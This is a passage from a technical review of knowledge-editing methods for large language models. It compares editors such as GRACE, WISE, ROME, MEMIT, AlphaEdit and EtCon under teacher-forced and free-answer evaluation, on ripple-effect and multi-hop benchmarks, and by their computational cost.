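These results can't be reliably merged into one ranking, because the same editor can get very different scores on nearly the same test. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues report a reliability of 1.00 for GRACE on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Jung and colleagues report 0.29 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the unedited model scored 0.28, so GRACE's edits hardly ever took effect in their set-up. For AlphaEdit, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues report a generality of 0.77, Jung and colleagues report 0.57, and Eskandar and colleagues report 0.88.

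Several differences in method stand in the way:

- **How the edits arrive.** AlphaEdit kept a reliability of 86.8% after 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 20, but only 2% after 7,000 single edits to the instruction-tuned version. The batches changed the weights 400 times, the single edits 7,000 times.
- **What locality means.** RLEdit's locality of 44.8% appears to measure agreement with the true answers, while WISE's 1.00 measures agreement with the unedited model, so the two numbers do not show which editor does less damage.
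- **What counts as a correct answer.** For most generality and locality questions, UniEdit accepts a token if it is among the model's five most probable choices, not only if it is the first.
- **Practice data.** SERAC, MEND, MALMEN, RLEdit and LightEdit can train on questions from the same dataset as the test. ROME, GRACE and MEMOIR do not.
- **The starting point.** The unedited model's reliability on ZsRE is 0.28 in the LightEdit experiments and 0.36 in the WISE experiments, so equal scores after editing can hide unequal gains.

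The MEMOIR paper's Mistral-7B scores for fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE match those in the WISE paper to the second decimal. They are probably the same measurements, so the agreement does not count as a replication.

Comparisons within one table avoid most of these problems, but they still depend on how carefully the researchers tuned the competing methods. Wang and colleagues tried GRACE with initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and its generality stayed low with all of them, so a poorly chosen radius is unlikely to explain GRACE's low generality in their experiments. Few of the other baseline scores come with a similar check.

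## Results when the edited model must answer freely

In most of the tests described so far, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing), cuts the output at the length of the target answer, or both. Neither happens when someone asks an edited model a question. Yang and colleagues measured how much these practices affect the results, and later papers have scored new editors in a similar way.

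### The QAEdit questions and the WILD procedure

QAEdit combines 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 11,313 from TriviaQA and 4,326 from OpenAI's SimpleQA. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which ROME and MEMIT need, and reworded the question. The unrelated prompts come from ZsRE. In one record, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the edit gives the answer "Horacio Coppola", and the rewording is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?".

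Yang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly before editing, which left 10,213 to 12,715 questions per model. Their procedure, WILD ("without intervention, live decoding"), changes four parts of the usual test.

| Part | Usual test | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bare question, worded as in the edit | The question after "Please answer the question:" |
| Decoding | The evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens | The model continues from its own tokens |
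| End of the answer | The length of the target | A full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker |
| Metric | Share of matching tokens | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong |

They tested six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b: MEND, ROME (in a corrected version), MEMIT, GRACE, WISE and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains on every token of the new answer. They did not test SERAC, MALMEN or in-context methods such as IKE, and acknowledged that in-context methods might do better at answering questions.

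### Single edits

The table gives reliability on QAEdit under the usual scoring, followed by reliability under WILD.

| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000, 0.611 | 1.000, 0.562 | 1.000, 0.560 |
| MEND | 0.942, 0.333 | 0.903, 0.544 | not tested |
| ROME | 0.955, 0.585 | 0.845, 0.555 | 0.987, 0.691 |
| MEMIT | 0.929, 0.552 | 0.850, 0.563 | 0.967, 0.649 |
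| GRACE | 0.983, 0.012 | 0.991, 0.018 | 0.999, 0.018 |
| WISE | 0.998, 0.216 | 0.979, 0.024 | 0.910, 0.121 |

On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. Interference between edits cannot explain the drop, because every edit started from the original model. The new questions cannot explain much of it either, because scores fell almost as far on ZsRE. Across all three models, the usual scoring gave 95.6% on both datasets, while WILD gave 38.9% on QAEdit and 43.8% on ZsRE.

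The ranking also changed, with GRACE and WISE, the two editors designed for long sequences, coming last on all three models. GRACE's edits seem to have had almost no effect. On Llama-3-8b, it scored 0.018 on the edited questions but 0.103 on rewordings of them. This would be expected if the model still answered as it did before editing, because it had failed every original question but could probably answer a few when they were reworded.

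### Which change lowers the scores most

Yang and colleagues then varied the parts of the procedure separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Their results can be arranged as steps from the usual test to WILD, with each step keeping the earlier changes.

| Procedure | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
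| Add the instruction | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Stop supplying correct tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Use a judge | 0.751 | 0.789 | 0.707 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Let the model end its answer | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

For every editor except GRACE, the last step causes the largest drop. Edited models often give the right answer and then keep writing. For example, after an edit set "April 1st" as the answer to "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", the model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The first two words match the target answer, so cutting the output there hides the mistake.

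The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps. Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 7.9 points when the instruction was present, but by only 1.8 points with the bare question. Letting the model end its own answer lowered scores far more without the instruction, taking FT-M from 1.000 to 0.202. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer. In these tests, revealing the length inflated most scores more than revealing the content did.

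Another edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics by writing "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. This correctly names the winner, but WILD's instructions for the judge count repeated answers as wrong. WILD's scores therefore combine failures to produce the new fact with failures to stop after producing it.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) objects that such judges are highly sensitive to their instructions and cannot show whether an edit has replaced the old knowledge inside the model. The choice of judge probably matters little for answers cut to the target length, where ROME scored 0.783 with exact matching and 0.789 with the judge. The second objection applies to any test based only on a model's output.

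### Could GRACE and WISE be repaired?

WILD already uses stop tokens, but cutting each answer to the length of the target shows how much perfect stopping would help. With the instruction in place, perfect stopping would raise WISE's score from 0.108 to 0.482 but GRACE's only from 0.000 to 0.003, so GRACE must have a different problem.

GRACE's keys depend heavily on how a prompt ends, and every WILD prompt ends in "A:", whereas the edited prompt ended with the question. Most queries therefore probably fall outside the edit's radius, and a larger radius did not improve GRACE's generality in the WISE experiments. Making each edit with the same instruction in front might restore the match, but only for users whose prompts end the same way. HoReN averages over much of the prompt, so it might handle this better, but its ZsRE tests cut answers off at the target length and so did not test free answers.

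One could add a stop token to the end of every new answer when editing with WISE. Yang and colleagues did not try this, and their results suggest that about half of the edits would still fail.

Changing how an editor is run can affect its results. FT-M normally trains on one edit until the model has learned it, then moves to the next. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead made repeated passes over all 1,000 ZsRE edits, which raised FT-M's reliability on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 75.3% to 99.7% and its generality from 67.2% to 91.8%. But this requires keeping every past edit and retraining on the whole collection when a new one arrives. Repeated passes might help WISE, whose edits share weights, but would do little for GRACE, which trains a separate vector for each edit.

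### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one at a time, choosing questions that all three unedited models had answered wrongly. The table gives reliability and locality under WILD.

| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.531, 0.072 | 0.454, 0.204 | 0.229, 0.004 |
| MEND | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | not tested |
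| ROME | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001, 0.028 | 0.001, 0.000 |
| MEMIT | 0.002, 0.000 | 0.002, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| GRACE | 0.015, 1.000 | 0.018, 1.000 | 0.022, 1.000 |
| WISE | 0.195, 0.184 | 0.060, 0.003 | 0.072, 0.104 |

FT-M averaged 40.5% for reliability, but it changed most of the unrelated answers. The other five editors averaged 2.8%. (The paper gives 9.3% for them, which is actually the average of all six.)

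WISE lost its usual advantage in locality. Even under the usual scoring, its locality was between 0.21 and 0.74 on QAEdit, compared with about 1.00 on ZsRE. This may be because some of QAEdit's edits come from Natural Questions, the same source as the unrelated prompts, which would make it harder for WISE's router to separate the two.

Larger batches did not solve the problem. MEMIT did best with all edits in one batch and FT-M with one edit at a time, but neither reached 30% after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b. MEND scored zero at every batch size. MEMIT began to decline well before 1,000 edits. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches of 20, the first batch's reliability dropped sharply as they added later batches, and each new batch worked less well than the one before.

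Results were similar for a larger model, Llama2-13B, on which Ren and colleagues report that ROME's reliability was 57.4% for single edits and 0.5% for sequential ones.

### Testing only what the model gets wrong

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that before any edits, Llama2-7B already scored 37.5% on ZsRE and 61.4% on WikiBio, a set of biographical facts. They built a test called HalluEditBench on which every unedited model scores zero. Starting from 143,557 Wikidata facts, they discarded those with several possible answers and, for each of three models, kept only the questions it answered wrongly. They tested each model on about 2,000 of these questions.

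On HalluEditBench, FT-M corrected only about 60% of the errors made by Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, though it had scored nearly 100% on older datasets. GRACE ranked first on the edited questions but last under WILD. Both tests use questions the model first got wrong, so the difference probably comes from the scoring. Yang and colleagues list HalluEditBench among the papers whose evaluation uses teacher forcing carried over from earlier code.

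Even after the questions were filtered, the unedited models answered some reworded, multiple-choice and yes-or-no versions correctly, so the baseline score for generality is above zero. GRACE scored below that baseline on every type of question.

HalluEditBench also covers stating the new fact in the prompt, a method that the WILD experiments left out. This approach came second on edited questions and was the only one that clearly improved answers to the other versions of those questions. However, the model was less likely to keep the edited answer when a user insisted that it was wrong.

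### EtCon rewards the model for its own answers

Later papers have used free answers to test new editors. *CrispEdit* (2026) follows WILD, with and without the instruction, and allows answers of up to 40 tokens. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses free answers during training as well as testing.

EtCon first makes the edits one at a time. For each edit, the original model writes out a line of reasoning, and EtCon replaces its final answer with the new fact. It then trains a few feed-forward layers on this text. To limit the change, it compares each token's probability $p$ with its probability $p_{\text{old}}$ before the current edit, and maximises

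$$\min\big(r,\ \text{clip}(r,\, 0.4,\, 1.6)\big), \qquad r = \frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here "clip" keeps $r$ between 0.4 and 1.6, so raising a token's probability beyond 1.6 times its earlier value brings no further gain. For a token that starts at 10%, the gain stops at 16%.

The second stage, consolidation, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each edited question, and a set of rules scores them. Training favours answers that score above the group's average. If two answers score 1 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25, so each good answer counts as +0.75 and each bad one as −0.25. Correctness makes up 70% of the reward, and the rest depends on format, consistency and the absence of extra text.

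Li and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. The table shows percentages for reliability, generality and locality after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8, 2.4, 38.6 | 0.6, 0.8, 31.8 | 12.7, 12.5, 44.3 |
| FT-M | 16.6, 15.5, 29.3 | 27.9, 18.6, 10.5 | 34.1, 33.2, 30.1 |
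| AlphaEdit | 18.7, 14.0, 6.3 | 61.0, 43.8, 16.1 | 18.2, 14.9, 7.5 |
| GRACE | 5.5, 3.9, 37.9 | 2.1, 0.7, 32.1 | 15.4, 13.4, 34.2 |
| EtCon | 73.5, 63.1, 30.2 | 67.1, 53.4, 24.2 | 70.7, 62.7, 33.6 |

The unedited model got 2.8% of the ZsRE edits right, which suggests that most of its score of roughly 37% in token-match tests is partial credit. Even the unedited model scored below 50% on locality, so locality here seems to measure agreement with the true answers. MEMIT, which the table omits, scored below 1% on everything. EtCon's lead over AlphaEdit was large on ZsRE and QAEdit but only six points on CounterFact reliability.

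Nearly all of EtCon's success depends on its second stage, consolidation. The first stage alone reached 3.3% reliability on CounterFact. Adding consolidation to other editors also helped, raising FT-M from 16.6% to 62.9% on ZsRE and AlphaEdit from 18.7% to 50.4%. Applying consolidation to the unedited model raised the score only from 2.8% to 5.2%, probably because reinforcement learning can only reward a new fact if the model sometimes generates it. An edit therefore has to make the fact at least slightly probable first.

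The reward also has to discourage cheating. One edit changed the football coach Fernando Santos's citizenship from Portugal to the United States. Without the penalty for extra text, the model answered with both countries. Without the reward for consistency, it answered the United States and then changed its answer to Portugal.

The comparison favours EtCon because only EtCon trains on reasoned answers like those in the test. Its consolidation step also trains on the whole collection of edits after the sequence ends, so users would have to repeat it as facts changed. Fifteen of the step's 100 training steps took about an hour on eight H800 GPUs. With 3,000 ZsRE edits, EtCon's reliability fell from 73.5% to 58.2% and its generality from 63.1% to 48.7%, while FT-M fell nearly to zero.

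### Keeping ordinary answers good during editing

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, try to preserve the model's ability to write ordinary answers while it is being edited. Their editor, GLIME, combines three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{edit}} + L_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{replay}}.$$

The first makes the new answer more probable, and the third repeats three earlier edits. The second uses an ordinary request $u$, unrelated to the edit, with a better reply $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$:

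$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log p(y^+ \mid u) - \log p(y^- \mid u)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so this loss is small when the model assigns a much higher probability to the better reply than to the worse one. GLIME also removes the part of each gradient that points in the directions of recent updates, much as KDE does for WISE's side memory.

The next table shows reliability on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first with teacher forcing and then when the model answers freely. The model received either 1,000 edits from MQuAKE, a dataset of linked facts, or 743 from ZsRE.

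| Editor | MQuAKE | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.310, 0.035 | 0.378, 0.021 |
| WISE | 0.479, 0.193 | 0.379, 0.073 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.912, 0.604 | 0.882, 0.538 |
| GLIME | 0.937, 0.830 | 0.915, 0.670 |

A free answer passes if the target appears anywhere in its first 16 tokens, so extra text after the target is not penalized. GRACE and WISE still did badly, which is further evidence that teaching the edited models when to stop would not be enough to fix them. In one example, an edit changed the film director Frank R. Strayer's citizenship to Canadian. When asked about his citizenship, the model edited with GRACE answered that it had no information about him. The model edited with WISE repeated "Canada", which passes this test, but it also repeated "Canada" when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty.

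The lenient rule does not account for GLIME's lead. When GPT-4o judged the MQuAKE answers instead, GLIME's reliability was 0.775.

Removing the preference loss barely changed reliability on MQuAKE (0.830 to 0.826) and lowered generality from 0.800 to 0.745, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 0.633 to 0.014. The preference loss therefore seems to matter more for using a fact in an unfamiliar format than for recalling it. Replay did more for recall, since removing it cut reliability to 0.657. In a longer ZsRE run, AlphaEdit's scores dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME's declined much more slowly up to 5,000.

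### Several edits about one subject

Instructions in the prompt can also make an edit fail, even if it works with the original wording. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* for edits to several facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. MEMIT computes its key from the subject's name, so the two facts have nearly the same key but need different values. An existing variant, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one value from which the later layers can produce both answers.

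On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT-Merge succeeded on 99.2% of these edits in their original wording but only 75.5% as questions with instructions. Liu and colleagues explain the drop by comparing two distances. If $k$ is the original key, $k'$ the key under the new prompt and $\Delta$ the weight change, the edit's contribution to the output moves by

$$D = \|\Delta(k' - k)\|.$$

The tolerance $R$ is the largest random disturbance of the value that leaves the edited answer intact at least 90% of the time. $R$ averaged 92.9 with one fact per subject. With several facts per subject, it fell to 23.3, below the average $D$ of 26.1.

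Their editor, RoSE, is designed to reduce $D$ and increase $R$. It replaces MEMIT's old-knowledge matrix $C_0$ with the identity matrix, because the inverse of $C_0$ magnifies small differences between keys in directions that ordinary text seldom uses. This replacement lowered the average $D$ to 17.4. RoSE also finds the shared value using eight wordings of each fact, so the answer depends less on any one phrasing.

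RoSE scored 98.9% on the original wording and 86.7% with instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 87.3% with instructions, compared with 75.1% for MEMIT-Merge. The reason for the improvement is less clear. Liu and colleagues call the failure a deterministic result of $D$ exceeding $R$, but MEMIT-Merge still answered three quarters of the questions correctly when the average $D$ exceeded $R$. In addition, $R$ measures random disturbances, whereas a new prompt moves the output in a particular direction.

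Removing $C_0$ did little harm to unrelated facts, with a locality of 63.3% for RoSE and 63.8% for MEMIT-Merge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the keys of different subjects being nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in one comparison. Edits can still affect closely related subjects. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of about 0.5, and with both editors, an edit about who released the iPhone 16 also changed the answer for the iPhone 11. Even small overlaps could add up over thousands of edits, but RoSE's tests do not cover long sequences. RoSE also requires all the facts about a subject to be in the same batch.

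## What the three scores leave out: general ability, linked facts and cost

A model can pass a locality test and still have lost some of its ability to reason or write. ZsRE, for example, checks only one short answer per edit. Suppose editing gives a model a 1% chance of making an error at each token. It would complete a three-token answer without error 97% of the time, but a 200-token calculation only 13% of the time.

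Researchers therefore also run edited models on ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

### How many edits a model could take in 2024

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made CounterFact edits one at a time and ran benchmarks as the edits accumulated. Besides four familiar editors, they tested PMET, a relative of MEMIT, and KN, which changes individual neurons. The table gives MMLU accuracy for Llama2-7B, which scored 45.9% before editing.

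| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | GRACE | MEND | KN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 42.7 | 45.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 24.0 | 45.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 0 | 45.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | not listed | 0 | 45.7 | 0 | 45.7 | 0 |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores zero has stopped giving valid answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

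Li and colleagues concluded that editing harms all abilities about equally, but longer answers seem to suffer first. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama2-7B had lost 3% of its MMLU score and almost a third of its GSM8K score, which fell from 14.4% to 9.9%. In one GSM8K problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited model correctly gave the total as 366. After 50 ROME edits it answered 9, and after 100 it only repeated "4."

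The table's GRACE and MEND columns may be misleading. GRACE does not change the original weights and kept a locality of 1.00 in the WISE experiments, so its fall to zero may come from a fault in the set-up. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the edits succeeded, so MEND's steady scores may only mean that its edits barely changed the model.

They also concluded that larger models and instruction-tuned models withstand editing better. Their figures give little support to the claim about size. After ten ROME edits, a Pythia model with about 1 billion weights scored 25.5% on MMLU, while the 12-billion-weight version scored 2.6%. The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama2-7B had lost less of its GSM8K score than the base version, but the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B scored zero on MMLU while its base version still scored 24.6%. ROME's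 results for the chat version of Llama are nearly identical to those for the base version, which suggests a mix-up.

A few dozen edits were also found to weaken a model's safety. In ToxiGen, one of the two tests used, the model classifies text as hateful or not. Llama2-7B's score rose from 42.8% to 49.8% after 100 ROME edits, by which point it could no longer answer MMLU questions, so this score is a poor guide to safety in a damaged model.

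### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked the damage more closely. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one CounterFact fact at a time. About every ten edits, they checked whether the model still had its earlier edits and could still do four language tasks, such as judging a sentence's sentiment.

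With ROME, the decline had two phases. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, facts about neighbouring subjects and some of its skill at the four tasks. Then a single edit wiped out almost everything, and later edits stopped working. This collapse came after between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts.

Gupta and colleagues call these final edits "disabling edits". When they applied one as the first edit to a model, it broke that model too, moving the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. When ROME collapses therefore depends partly on when such a fact appears in the sequence of edits. MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 single edits on GPT-J, and the edit that broke the model did no such harm on its own. Its collapse seems to result from accumulated weight changes, which later least-squares editors try to control.

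New edits made with ROME succeed right up to the collapse, so testing only those edits would miss the first phase. General benchmarks can reveal damage earlier. For example, GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT lost its ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. But each task had only 200 test examples, so differences of a few points may be noise.

### Newer editors on general benchmarks

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that weight editors can now make thousands of edits before a model's general ability collapses, at least when the edits are made in batches. In the RLSEdit experiments, Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B at intervals up to 10,000 edits, using nine benchmarks of language understanding, general knowledge, arithmetic and programming. RLSEdit preserved these abilities best. AlphaEdit kept up at first but dropped noticeably later, while ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning declined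 more.

The size of the gap between methods depends on the model. After 10,000 edits, Wang and colleagues also measured how closely each model's text about edited subjects resembled suitable Wikipedia articles. On Llama-3-8B, RLSEdit scored 26.3, AlphaEdit 4.6 and MEMIT 3.5. On Qwen2.5-7B, RLSEdit scored 31.6, AlphaEdit 31.4 and MEMIT 1.6.

The designers ran these tests themselves, and they applied the edits in batches of 100, so each model was updated only 100 times. Applying the same 10,000 edits one at a time would be a harder test.

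Very small changes in benchmark scores can also mislead. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROME and AlphaEdit changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.21%. But the paper mainly tested GPT-2 models and GPT-J, and unedited GPT-2 XL scored only 21% on MMLU in the 2024 tests. That is no better than guessing, so its MMLU score would reveal little even if editing had removed some of its knowledge.

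### Facts that should change together

When Andy Burnham becomes prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the UK prime minister?" also changes. The answer to "In which city does Andy Burnham work?" changes from Manchester, where he was mayor, to London. Neither question rewords the edit, so a generality test doesn't include them.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses facts from Wikidata and has six kinds of test. Applied to the Burnham edit where possible, they are:

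- Logical generalisation: facts that follow by a rule, such as which office Burnham holds.
- Compositionality I: facts about the new answer, such as whom the prime minister is married to.
- Compositionality II: questions that reach the edited subject indirectly, such as "Who heads the government of the country where Big Ben stands?"
- Subject aliasing: the same question about "Britain" instead of "the UK".
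- Preservation: earlier answers that remain true. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Tyka Nelson is still his sister.
- Relation specificity: other facts about the subject, such as the capital of the UK.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that succeeded and only questions for which the model knew the required facts before the edit. A failure on relation specificity therefore means the edit disrupted something the model used to get right. On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed only 37.6% of these tests, MEMIT 39.1% and MEND 34.4%, so a single edit often damaged other facts about the same subject, which CounterFact does not test.

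ROME and MEMIT scored between 35% and 39% on the two compositionality tests, while MEND scored 17.0% and 13.6%. MEND did best on logical generalisation, with 39.1% to ROME's 26.5%. Logical generalisation was harder for popular subjects. ROME's score on GPT-J fell from 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects to 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more facts linked to them.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. On the random subjects, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 82.5% over the six tests with this method and 48.7% with ROME. In a sample of 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer or no real answer, such as "unknown".

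In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) repeated the comparison with newer editors, using the same 100 edits for every method. The table gives overall accuracy on RippleEdits as a percentage.

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved edit in the prompt | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| WISE | 34.3 | 14.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| ROME | 13.1 | 14.5 |
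| Unedited model | 7.4 | 15.2 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the three editors did clearly better than no editing. WISE's scores are not strictly comparable with the other two, because it accumulated all 100 edits while ROME and AlphaEdit started over for each one.

### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to chains of two to four facts. In one example, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. One edit changes WALL-E's creator to James Watt, and another moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. To answer "Beijing", the model must combine both edits with a fact it already stores, that Watt worked at the university.

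MQuAKE tests edited models on chained questions, which require combining linked facts. It has 9,218 questions based on false edits and 1,868 based on real changes in Wikidata. Each question has three wordings, and the model passes if it answers any of them correctly. Methods that edit the model's weights scored poorly even under this lenient rule. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly according to the old facts. After MEMIT edits, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the chained questions. Prompting it to reason step by step raised this score to 11.8%, and raised the score after ROME edits from 7.4% to 19.9%.

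Zhao and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In GPT-2 Large, two-step questions also relied on parts of the middle and late layers that were inactive during simple recall. If the model works out the subject only in a later layer, it may already have passed the layer where ROME or MEMIT made the edit.

Prompt-based methods avoid this by breaking the question up. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues introduced, prompts an unedited model to go through four steps for each link in the chain:

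1. Write the next sub-question.
2. Answer it from memory.
3. Retrieve the stored edit that is most similar to the sub-question.
4. Replace the answer if the edit contradicts it.

GPT-J with MeLLo scored 38.9% when the store held the edits for one question at a time. Its score fell to 14.2% when the store held the edits for 3,000 questions, still well above MEMIT's 5.4%. The score for GPT-3.5, a stronger model, fell from 52.1% to 30.9%.

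*DeepEdit* (2024) reports that 998 answers in the original 3,000-question set were wrong when all the edits applied together, because edits for some questions changed the answers to others. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024, so results from before and after that date may not be comparable.

### Recent multi-step results

The gap between the two families remains large on newer models. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared them on MQuAKE's false edits. The scores are percentages.

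| Family | Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | Fine-tuning | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Changed weights | ROME | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt-based | MeLLo | 30.4 | 33.1 |
| Prompt-based | EditCoT | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| Prompt-based | ToE | 53.1 | 38.9 |

ToE, the method proposed in the same paper, tries several sub-questions at each step, so one bad step need not ruin the answer. A separate small model decides whether a retrieved edit should replace the main model's answer, because language models tend to rely on their stored knowledge instead. ToE was the best method in this comparison, but rewording the questions reduced its scores to 27.9% and 13.9%.

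More recent weight editors do not close the gap unless their designers target linked facts. On GPT-2 XL, Zhao and colleagues measured multi-step accuracy of 12.5% for ROME, 9.5% for AlphaEdit, 8.5% for MEMIT and 8.4% for WISE. *CaKE* (2025), which fine-tunes the model on made-up multi-step questions about each new fact, reached 40.5%. Zhao and colleagues' own editor, MCircKE, reached 49.0%. It finds the connections in the network that matter for a multi-step question and trains only the parts they join.

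MCircKE may have an unfair advantage because it appears to build the question it traces from the same chain of facts that the test uses. A real user could not know which linked questions people will ask.

MQuAKE can also reward an editor for applying edits too freely. Singh took 1,689 questions from MQuAKE, CounterFact and a third dataset and tried every option a router could choose. Ignoring the stored edits was never the only option that gave the right answer, because every question asked for an answer that an edit had changed. When Singh removed the relevant edit for half of the questions, the best possible router beat a fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts and QA-hard do include questions that an editor should leave alone, so Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure the decision to use or ignore edits at all is too broad.

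In a chain of linked facts, an editor still has to identify the facts that have no edit. Singh's system first scored 5.0% because it stopped whenever it found no edit for a step. Letting the model answer those steps from memory raised the score to 47.5%.

### What each method costs

The editors that run fastest often need the most preparation. The table's times per edit come from Li and colleagues (2024), who made 100 edits to Llama2-7B using one graphics processor from servers with RTX A6000 and RTX 4090 cards. The other figures come from the papers that introduced each method between 2022 and 2025, or are calculated from the sizes reported there.

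| Editor | Time per edit | Added work per query | Storage growth per edit | Needs practice edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 9.9 s | None | None | No |
| MEMIT | 24 s | None | None | No |
| MEND | 1.4 s | None | None | Yes |
| SERAC | 0.8 s | Compares the query with every edit | About 3 KB | Yes |
| GRACE | 1.2 s | Compares the query with every key | At most two vectors and a radius | No |
| WISE-Merge | not measured | About 3% more time | None after a fixed 90 MB | No |
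| WISE-Retrieve | not measured | About 7% more time after 3,000 edits | A new matrix whenever one fills up | No |
| MEMOIR | not measured | Compares the query with every mask | 1.8 KB, plus a fixed 117 MB | No |
| IKE | No training | Processes 32 examples with every query | The text of the edit | Yes, as examples |

The times leave out preparation, such as training MEND's hypernetwork or collecting MEMIT's sample of old knowledge. They also vary widely between papers. Li and colleagues estimate that 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama2-7B would take about 120 hours on an RTX A6000, while Liu and colleagues reported 15 to 18 hours for LLaMA-3-8B in 2026.

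Making edits together can save much more time. In the 2022 MEMIT paper, MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, about a hundredth of a second each, while ROME took 12.3 hours. MEND's speed was of little use, though, because its edits barely changed the model. RLSEdit computed its updates 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as AlphaEdit in batches of 100 to 500 edits.

Methods that store edits outside the weights can add an edit almost instantly (5 to 15 milliseconds in Singh's system), but they then add work to every query. If retrieval added 0.05 seconds to each query, the extra time over about 200,000 queries would equal the time ROME needs for 1,000 edits at the rate in the table. Multi-step prompting adds far more work per query. With its published settings, ToE can generate up to 27 sub-questions before it answers, and the model must also answer each one.

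Methods that add parts to the model can also be incompatible with fast serving software. Li and colleagues point out that GRACE and SERAC do not work with standard programs such as vLLM. Unedited Llama2-7B took 840 minutes to complete the MMLU benchmark without vLLM, compared with 103 minutes with it. Losing vLLM could matter far more than WISE's few per cent, though engineers could fix this by adding support for a particular editor.
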